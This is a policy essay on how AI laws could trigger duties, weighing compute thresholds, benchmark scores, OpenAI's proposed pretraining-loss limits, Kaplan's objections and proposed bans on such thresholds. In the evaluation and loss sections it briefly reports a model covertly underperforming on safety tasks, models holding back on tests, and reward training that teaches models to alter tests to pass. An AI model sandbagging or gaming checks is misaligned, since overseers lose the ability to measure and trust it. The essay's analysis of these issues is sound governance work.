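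Regulators could improve the count by adjusting it for better algorithms, which gives a measure called effective compute. If a developer's methods were six times as efficient as those of a reference year, 2 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26 and cross the American threshold. Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. An auditor would need to know how efficient the developer's secret methods were, so regulators would lose one of the main advantages of compute, which is that outsiders can verify it without learning those secrets.

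Epoch AI also suggests regulating companies instead of models, which looks more promising. A company's spending on AI research is known before it trains its next model, and accountants can check it. Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is the best early filter is therefore easier to defend if compute is compared only with other measures of models, rather than with every measure a law could use.

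A spending threshold would miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply, and it would cover a large company that spent heavily on harmless ones. It would also identify only the company. If the law then required that company to test its most capable models, regardless of the compute used to train them, someone would still have to decide which models those were, and compute would not be a reliable way to decide.

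## Why benchmark and evaluation scores are hard to use as triggers

A regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn more from testing whether a model can carry one out than from counting the operations used to train it. Unlike compute thresholds, capability scores also don't go out of date when algorithms improve, because a model with the same ability gets the same score even if it took a tenth of the compute to train. A capability trigger could therefore cover the frontier models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, if the test were good. Several results from 2026 suggest that this condition is hard to meet.

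### Scores depend on the test setup

Testers connect a model to software, often called a harness, that presents the task, supplies tools and limits how long the model may work. This setup can change the model's score. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, the test's maker. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A trigger at 75% on the standard setup would cover Fable and exempt Astra, even though Astra can solve the whole test with the adapted setup.

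The software can also come from another company. PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can improve a smaller model through further training, a skill relevant to concerns about AI speeding up AI research. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1% without a special harness and 44.7% with Locus, a system built by the company Intology. If the trigger were 40%, Intology's software would put Opus 5 above it without any change to the model. The law would then have to specify which of the two companies owed the duty.

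A legislature could prescribe one standard test setup, which would make scores comparable but understate what users with better tools can do with a model. It could instead use the best score anyone has achieved. That would reflect the danger more accurately, but developers couldn't predict the score, and their legal duties might arise months after release.

### Tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, used to be a leading test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Because exposure in training raises scores and faulty grading lowers them, a regulator couldn't fix the problem just by moving the threshold.

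Even a sound test can quickly become outdated. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 100%. Few legislatures could choose a threshold and pass a bill in that time, and once every leading model scores 100%, the test no longer distinguishes them. The European Commission could react faster by adding benchmarks through a delegated act, but even that would take months.

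Keeping the questions secret helps a benchmark stay useful for longer. But a developer that can't see the test can't work out in advance whether the law will cover its model, and being able to predict this is the main attraction of a bright-line rule.

### What an average hides

In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show how badly it can fail.

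Which of these matters depends on the harm. Suppose a model finds a working attack in only 5% of attempts. An attacker who can try 50 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, will succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Now suppose that a different attack needs 20 steps in a row and the model gets each step right 97% of the time. It will complete the attack in only about 54% of attempts (0.97^20). These calculations assume that attempts and steps are independent, which is rarely true, but they show why a 5% score can be more alarming than a 97% score, and why using the same threshold for both would misclassify at least one of them.

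Another problem is that capability evaluations with human participants tend to be small. Suppose 4 of 20 novices complete a simulated step of a biological attack without a model and 8 of 20 complete it with one. The model appears to double the success rate, but if it gave no help, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. A law that imposed duties whenever the measured success rate doubled would sometimes be triggered by chance.

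### Who controls the score, and when it exists

Developers usually run the tests on their own models and can choose the setup, the number of attempts and the version they submit. The model's behavior may also affect the result. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models covertly underperformed on some tasks.

High scores are better evidence than low ones. A model that completes a cyberattack under controlled conditions has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may not have had the right tools, or may have held back. A trigger that exempts every model below a certain score treats all these failures as evidence of safety.

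A score also exists only once there is a model to test, so it can't be used, as a compute threshold can, to make a developer secure its computers before there is a model to steal. By the time anyone has run a capability evaluation, staff may already be using the model and a thief could already have copied it.

Pretraining loss is a partial exception. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A leading AI company has also proposed basing a limit on it.

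### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote in September that no company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

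The November proposal was about how to measure when to stop. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so tracking how well models predict is the key to understanding progress. As a first step, OpenAI published its models' prediction losses. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.99 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gave it about 47%.

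Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the core of the proposal. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross the first one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

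This would be an industry commitment, and the proposal doesn't name anyone to judge whether a company has kept it. But a legislature could use the same limit as a trigger, so the limit's strengths and weaknesses are relevant to law.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It remains useful because testers can replace the test text with newer text, and models are still far from predicting text perfectly. Unlike compute, loss also reflects improvements in algorithms.

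Companies could soon reach the limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. If the industry needed a year to agree on a number, several companies might already have passed it by then.

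### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December by publishing his company's loss curve and giving three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit. First, loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) had similarly argued that AI laws in general assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

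Kaplan cites models with similar losses but different scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, tabulates the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The next table gives four OpenAI models, with scores from Epoch AI's public index for comparison.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
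|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128–130, depending on version |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

If o1 started from GPT-4o, as Epoch AI guesses, the equal losses are to be expected, and the whole gain of about 15 points came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 is the stronger case against a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, concludes that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have done that. Epoch AI's figures support Kaplan's ranking, since even the top of its error range for GPT-4.5 (139.3) is below the bottom of its range for o3 (143.9).

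These examples all come from 2024 and 2025, when pretraining was improving slowly and reinforcement learning quickly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. Loss has been falling fast again since early 2026, so it may distinguish the latest models better than it distinguished GPT-4o from o3.

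A newer estimate suggests that loss still misses about half of the progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Anyone can download these models, so Ivanov could measure their losses on the same text. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year:

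6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if companies responded to a cap by putting more effort into the later stages, in which case the cap would slow them less.

### How to make a loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that choices about training and measurement can shift the loss without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that actually occur.

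A subtler version shows how little a developer would need to change. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer makes it give a probability of one in a million to the correct token in 1% of cases. Each of those tokens then has a loss of about 13.8, and the average becomes:

0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.89

The model's measured result would have moved most of the way back to GPT-4's 0.91, but its users might not notice if the affected tokens were unusual symbols or rare spellings.

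Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear. They think this would probably expose egregious cheating. They are less sure that anyone could define cheating, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokens or to train a model on something other than predicting the next token.

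Loss can mislead when nobody is manipulating it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every yes-or-no question. It is right every time, with an average loss of 0.51. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10.

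Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Kaplan points out that each company has measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.70 per token would stop only the second.

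This problem is easier to solve. A tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for the problem was not hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all companies. The choice of text may not matter much, since Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other material.

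### Moving work to the unmeasured stage

The third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would, Kaplan expects, lead companies to expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. "That may be a more dangerous path," Kaplan writes, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

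The danger comes from flawed rewards. If a coding exercise rewards a model for passing tests, and the model can pass by altering them, training will reinforce the alteration. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of such exercises and has some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore reduce one risk while increasing another. Kaplan's evidence for this is suggestive at best. According to oaoage, he acknowledges that it is preliminary and that no solid science of alignment exists yet.

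Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, without using them on their largest models. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused progress an overhang. A rival could steal it, and a company could use it to catch up very quickly once the limit rose or the company decided to break the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would prefer rules that also slowed research on pretraining methods. Even so, they support a loss limit judged by a reasonable third party, because a temporary delay provides more time and companies could improve an imperfect standard later.

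### Combining several measures

Kaplan still proposes tracking loss, along with a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other companies, and outside evaluators working inside each company would check what that company was doing.

Pachocki partly agrees with this position. The original proposal mentioned "other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues list progress outside pretraining among four weaknesses that Pachocki himself identified. The two scientists disagree mainly about how much a limit should depend on loss.

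A rule that used several measures as a trigger would also have to specify how they combine. For example, the conditions could be a loss below 0.89 and a score above 140 on Anthropic's index. If meeting either condition is enough, the rule covers GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. If a model has to meet both, the rule covers none of the four models in the table, because GPT-4.5 fails the capability condition and the others fail the loss condition. The first version would be harder to evade, since a developer would have to keep every measure from meeting its condition, but it would also produce more false alarms, because an error in any one measure is enough to cover a harmless model.

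A single index avoids that choice but has other problems. Epoch AI's index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point on it does not correspond to a fixed amount of danger. Its estimates are also imprecise for some models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145, with an error range from 139.5 to 152.5, so nobody could say with confidence whether a law with a trigger of 145 covered it.

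An outside evaluator who can see the training code, choose the setup and rerun the tests is much harder to mislead than a regulator who only receives a number. But the trigger then depends largely on the evaluator's judgment and starts to resemble a standard. This is unavoidable with Kaplan's list, because there is no agreed scale for a model's ability to evade monitoring.

### Goodhart's law and legal duties

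Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop working once people use it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, when statistical relationships that had held for years broke down after governments started to rely on them. The usual explanation is that a measure tracks what people care about only as long as nobody gains much by changing the measure alone.

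AI developers now mostly want high scores, which attract customers, so the distortions they introduce, such as a favourable setup or training on material that resembles the test, tend to push scores up. A legal duty that began at a fixed score would instead reward developers for staying below it. Goodhart's law predicts that models would then cluster just below that score, and that developers would use weaker setups for official tests than for advertising and work more on abilities that the test leaves out. Kaplan's third objection is a prediction of the last kind.

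Commercial pressure would limit some of this. A company that tells its customers a model scores 90% would struggle to tell a regulator that it scores 60% on the same test. But the company could stop publishing that score and advertise the model's score on a different test.

How easily a developer can game a measure depends largely on what the developer must give up to change it. Cutting compute usually weakens the model, but a developer gives up almost nothing by raising the loss from 0.76 to 0.89 in the example above. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers could easily worsen perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game. If so, loss may be harder to game than most benchmarks but easier to game than compute.

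The incentive to distort a test also depends on the size of the duty that a high score triggers. A developer has little reason to distort a test to avoid publishing a report, but far more if a high score would stop it from selling a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act creates a weak incentive because it treats benchmark results only as evidence. A ban on systems with "precursor" traits would create a very strong one. These predictions remain untested because no AI law yet attaches a duty to a fixed score.

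## What a ban on AI score thresholds would do

Thresholds based on training compute or test scores misclassify some models, and developers would have more reason to distort these figures if heavier duties depended on them. A legislature might respond by forbidding officials to use the figures as thresholds, as Congress did with quality-adjusted life years in 2010. The case for such a ban depends partly on whether the reasons for the health ban apply to AI.

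### Whether the reasons carry over

The QALY ban mainly reflects the view that it is wrong to value a disabled person's survival below someone else's, however accurate the health weights are. Critics of compute thresholds object instead to the metric's inaccuracy. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that any count of operations will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They still want clear cutoffs, because a qualitative test with many parts would leave developers too uncertain. They ask lawmakers to choose the metric more carefully.

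Counting a model's operations doesn't wrong anyone in the way that counting a year of a patient's life as 60% of a healthy person's might. A company whose harmless model exceeds 10^26 operations can reasonably complain about the cost of complying. If the count is an inaccurate measure of risk, a more accurate measure would resolve the objection.

Unlike the ban on QALY thresholds, which protects patients, a ban on AI thresholds would mostly protect developers. When a QALY threshold wrongly rejects a drug, the patient goes without it and may die. When a compute threshold wrongly covers a model, the developer writes a report and perhaps pays for an audit. If the report and audit cost $2 million, they are worth requiring whenever they lower the chance of a billion-dollar accident by more than 0.2 percentage points. Missing a dangerous model is the worse error, and it would mostly harm people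 outside the company.

This difference would shrink if AI thresholds deprived individuals of something. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval to run a home server because the server is too powerful. That would be closer to a refusal of treatment, but the thresholds in force are far too high to affect a home server. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations.

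The best argument for a ban is that a number can hide a value judgement. Setting a compute threshold at 10^26 operations instead of 10^25 affects how much risk the public has to accept before a developer must disclose anything. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no finding in machine learning shows that models above 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

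A threshold can also help people avoid responsibility. If a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, its developer can say that it obeyed the law and an official can say that the law didn't apply, although neither has asked whether the model is dangerous. A medical director who refuses a drug because it costs $120,000 per QALY can likewise use the number to avoid responsibility for the decision. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that some developers might stop training at the threshold to avoid regulation, which could leave their models more error-prone. They give no example of a developer that has done so.

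These are good reasons to make lawmakers explain their thresholds and to have someone examine models below them, but weaker reasons for a ban. This is because officials without a threshold still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and can more easily avoid disclosing what they decided. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". When the criteria are unspecified, a developer can't tell what would change the decision, and the public doesn't know what level of risk officials consider too high.

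### Right-to-compute laws

No legislator or scholar appears to have proposed an outright ban on compute or benchmark thresholds. The nearest law in force is the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). It allows state and local government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources only when the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software and machine learning, and the restrictions include laws, permits and tests.

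The Act doesn't single out any metric. If Montana required a permit to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, a challenger would attack the permit requirement, and the threshold would matter mainly as evidence of how well the rule fits its purpose. The state could argue that the rule is narrowly tailored because it exempts almost everyone. The challenger could reply that it covers harmless models, and that the state could protect the public with a less restrictive rule based on tests of dangerous abilities.

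If Montana only required developers to publish a report, the Act might not apply, because that requirement doesn't obviously restrict anyone's use of a computer. Most duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws are of this kind.

Section 1182(e) forbids officials to decide in a particular way, whereas Montana's law requires the government to justify the result. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, from the conservative advocacy group ALEC Action, describes how a similar bill "flips that burden onto the government". Under a law like Montana's, a state with good evidence could still defend a compute threshold.

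Montana's law does not override federal law or specify who may sue. The legislature could later pass a statute with a compute threshold. Courts would have grounds to block that statute only if they accepted the earlier law's finding that the state constitution's protections of property and free expression include a right to compute.

The Act imposes one safety duty, which has no numerical trigger. Anyone who deploys certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure, even in part, must write a risk management policy. Because the duty depends on what the system does, it could cover a small model that runs a power station but not a much larger chatbot.

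Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute come closest to opposing compute thresholds in principle. They want laws to regulate harmful conduct "rather than computational capacity as such", and they fear that SB 1047 would have made it easier to regulate smaller amounts of computing later. But a ban on the metric would not satisfy them, because they also object to vague licensing processes for advanced AI, which can work without a numerical threshold.

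Other states have been slow to follow Montana. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*, published by LSSC, a group that defends local authority, counted five right-to-compute measures in four states in late April 2026. Most drew on a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council.

Two of the five were in New Hampshire. LegiList's *CACR 6* records that the House rejected one, a constitutional amendment, in January 2026. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* lists the other, an ordinary bill, as sent for interim study and not enacted. The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* was still in a House committee in March. An earlier attempt in Idaho failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

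### An illustrative clause

A ban modelled on section 1182(e) might read as follows. This is an illustration, not a real bill:

> The Secretary of Commerce shall not develop or employ an amount of training compute or a benchmark score (or similar measure that stands in for the capability of an AI model) as a threshold to establish which models are dangerous. No agency shall utilize such a measure as a threshold to determine whether a legal duty applies to a model or its developer.

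The words "similar measure" would be harder to apply to AI metrics than to health measures. A court can ask whether a health measure gives less value to a life because of disability. There is no equivalent test for AI, because the objection to compute and benchmark scores is that they are poor proxies, and almost every practical trigger is a proxy, including revenue, spending and the number of users. A ban that listed specific metrics would leave regulators free to use substitutes, while a ban on proxies in general would leave them with little except case-by-case findings of danger.

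Another problem is that section 1182(e) stops officials from choosing a threshold themselves, but legislatures wrote the main AI thresholds. California's 10^26 threshold is part of SB 53, so a ban on agency thresholds would leave it in place. The European Commission can now adjust such figures, and a federal official could do so under the FRONTIER Act. The clause would prevent these adjustments, so it might preserve an outdated number. To have much effect, it would also have to override thresholds in existing statutes, and the following cases assume that it does.

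### Four cases

If the EU adopted the clause, it would clearly forbid using 10^25 operations as the trigger for notifying the Commission. The presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities might survive on the narrow reading of "as a threshold", because the developer can try to rebut it, so the number doesn't settle the matter alone.

If the clause also removed the presumption, the AI Act would still cover models with high-impact capabilities, but the Commission would have to gather evidence to establish that each model had them. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and without the notices the Commission might not know that some of them existed.

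California's strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Compute can still determine whether a company is covered, even though revenue matters too. A company with $600 million in revenue, for example, would escape the duties solely because its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations.

Removing only the compute condition would extend the duties to any company above $500 million that had trained a foundation model of any size. A bank that had trained a small language model for its staff might have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A court might refuse to widen the law that far and strike down the duties instead.

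A ban could also make the $500 million revenue condition unlawful, depending on which purpose a court accepted for it. If the condition is meant to spare companies that can't afford compliance, it doesn't measure capability. But Anthropic supported the exemption partly because it thought smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models, and on that view revenue is a proxy for capability.

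A lower revenue threshold would make the problem worse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act that defined frontier developers by compute and by revenue above $50 million. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the FRONTIER Act as part of the same framework, but that act has no revenue minimum for its lightest duties. Without the compute criterion, many ordinary companies would be left arguing about whether they develop foundation models under the June definition. Nothing in the FRONTIER Act's July definition would then separate a frontier developer from a university that trains a small foundation model.

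A panel of scientists might read benchmark results along with other evidence and advise an agency on which models to designate. The narrow reading of the ban would allow this as long as no fixed score decided the outcome. Under the reading that Persad draws from employment law, the designation could be unlawful if the scores played a substantial part in it.

Even under the narrow reading, a hidden cutoff would be hard to prove. Suppose the panel reviews twelve models and recommends the seven with the highest scores on one benchmark. If its choices were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 792. But a panel that never looked at the benchmark could produce the same list if it judged danger well and the benchmark measured danger accurately. The more accurate the benchmark, the harder it is to show from the results that the panel used it as a threshold, so a developer who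 saw the match and concluded that the panel had followed the benchmark might be wrong.

A federal law forbidding state legislatures to write compute thresholds into their laws would resemble the sports betting law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Murphy*. Congress could probably avoid this problem by giving developers a right against state enforcement of any duty that depends on training compute or a benchmark score. The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws would then be unenforceable. But each state could pass them again with a different trigger, so developers who wanted uniform rules might face more variation than before.

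Congress could stop the states more simply by overriding their laws, whatever trigger those laws use. The Great American AI Act draft would have done this for three years to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while keeping 10^26 in its own definition of a frontier model. A broader proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to FPF.

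### How regulators and developers would respond

American health payers changed the measure, relied on calculations made elsewhere, or used QALYs without a cutoff. AI regulators could do the same, and some of the measures they substituted could be converted directly into compute figures.

One is a limit on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists thresholds from proposals for international AI agreements, several of which use processing speed. One proposal would regulate computing clusters above 16 H100 chips. Two others set the threshold at 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, roughly the speed of 100 and 1,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, so a limit on chips also limits the compute available for training in a given time.

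A spending threshold can work in a similar way. At current rental prices, a law that covered training runs costing more than $140 million would cover much the same models as a threshold of 10^26 operations, though the two would cover increasingly different models as chip prices fell.

Regulators might also set thresholds on the computation a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing compute thresholds and finds none that imposes a duty based on this computation. A ban that named only training compute would still allow such thresholds, unless a court considered computation at run time a "similar measure".

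Lawmakers could instead regulate the uses of AI, but this might impose duties on many more businesses. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments when businesses used AI in decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Companies that dislike compute thresholds could find such rules worse.

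A state could also rely on a foreign regulator's judgement, for example by imposing duties on every model that the European Commission treats as having systemic risk. The example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is below the American threshold, but the state's law would cover it because of the European threshold. State officials would not have to count operations themselves.

Agencies could also rely on numbers that developers choose, such as the risk thresholds in the frameworks that the FRONTIER Act would require. A ban on thresholds set by agencies would not obviously apply to these, even if officials had privately suggested them.

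The effect of a ban would depend on which agencies it covers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a Treasury rule, in effect since January 2025, that prohibits certain American investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and requires notice of some investments above 10^23. A clause that bound only the Commerce Department would not affect this rule. The illustrative clause binds every agency when it decides whether a duty applies, so it could disable a national security rule that has little to do with complaints about burdens on American developers.

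Officials could also use compute without announcing it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat compute as a sign of risk even without a formal threshold, for example when they assess threats to national security. The narrow reading of the ban would allow this. But an official would be evading the ban if they covered every model above 10^26 operations and none below it, while attributing each decision to "advanced capabilities".

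Developers would gain more room to dispute whether a law covers them. They can already argue about what to count as training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated computation and abandoned branches of training would let developers hide substantial parts of their work. Suppose a final training run took 8 × 10^25 operations, restarts after failures took 1.5 × 10^25 and an abandoned branch took 10^25. The developer would exceed the American threshold only if all three counted, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26.

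Ball and Ramakrishnan foresee harder questions, such as how to treat models that keep learning after release. They also worry that states would answer differently, so one state could cover a model that another exempts. But a regulator can settle what counts as compute with a general rule, whereas people can dispute whether a model is dangerous with every new model.

Under the ban, developers could also claim that an agency had used training compute as a threshold if its file mentioned compute at all. Cautious officials might then leave compute out of their files, and would know less about the models they were judging.

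### Who could sue

Developers would have the clearest standing to enforce the ban in an American court. If an agency used a forbidden threshold to impose a duty on them, the cost of complying would be an injury that the court could remedy by setting aside the agency's decision.

The ban would be much less useful to people who feared a dangerous model. They would usually want more models covered, so it would help them only if officials had used a forbidden number to exempt a model. Even then, they would have to show that the exemption threatened them in particular, and a risk shared by the whole public might not be enough.

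An AI developer might have standing to sue if an agency regulated its model at 2 × 10^26 operations and exempted a rival's at 9 × 10^25. But it would probably ask the court to remove its own duties, not to extend them to the rival, so lawsuits under the ban would mostly reduce the number of regulated models. A drug manufacturer that sues Medicare under the QALY ban also acts for its own profit, but if it wins, the patients whom that ban is meant to protect may get the drug.

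No court appears to have decided who may challenge an AI threshold, so this is a prediction from general principles of standing.

### "Not solely" clauses

The section of the U.S. Code that contains the QALY ban also sets a milder limit. Subsection (b)(2) bars Medicare from denying coverage "solely on the basis of" comparative effectiveness research. A similar AI law could forbid an agency from restricting a model solely because of its training compute or a benchmark score.

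Many defenders of compute thresholds already want something like this. Heim and Koessler would use compute to trigger further scrutiny, not as the only basis for deciding which rules apply. The 2024 Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed that regulators require tests for every model above a threshold but restrict only those the tests show to be risky.

The clause would do much more harm if it covered tests as well as restrictions. An agency would then need other evidence of danger before it could require a test, but it often gets that evidence by testing. Transformer warned that requiring dangerous-capability tests for all new models, without an initial filter, would ruin many startups. If a full set of tests cost $500,000, testing the 81 models that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 would cost about $40 million, while testing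 1,000 models would cost $500 million.

An official can also easily satisfy a "not solely" clause on paper by basing the decision on the score and then adding a sentence about the model's coding ability. This would be harder if the law required officials to publish the other evidence and explain why it would matter without the score.

### Scores that can only add duties

Another option is to let a high score add duties but never let a low score remove them. Suppose every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI has to test its models and secure them against theft. A company whose model completed a simulated cyberattack would have to meet extra security requirements, while a company whose model failed would still have to meet the basic ones. This makes sense because high scores are better evidence than low ones.

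This caution would burden the developer of a harmless model. Under the EU's system, the developer can cite low benchmark scores to rebut the presumption, but a one-way rule would remove that defence. If the first trigger was too broad, the scores could not be used to correct it.

A one-way rule would also leave developers some incentive to avoid high scores. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that triggers based on dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for those properties or disclosing them. This would be especially harmful while the public gets much of its knowledge of the risks from developers. The rule would work better if the law required the tests and had outside evaluators run them.

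### Expiry dates

Legislators could keep compute thresholds but make each one expire. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, after 18 months a developer could stay below an unchanged threshold with a model that would have needed about 15 times as much compute at the start (6^1.5 ≈ 14.7). Someone would have to reconsider the figure when it expired, whereas California's annual reviews only produce recommendations. The Great American AI Act draft would have required the same kind of review, starting by January 2028.

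If the legislature missed the deadline, the duties would disappear with the threshold, so opponents would only have to delay a vote to end them. A fallback could reduce this risk. For example, the threshold could drop to a tenth of its old value if nobody replaced it, which would give large developers a reason to want a prompt review. The lower threshold would also cover many smaller developers, so the law would need a revenue or spending condition to protect them.

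### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make companies the main target of regulation. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier. Generalist legislators could track these companies more easily than changes in how models work.

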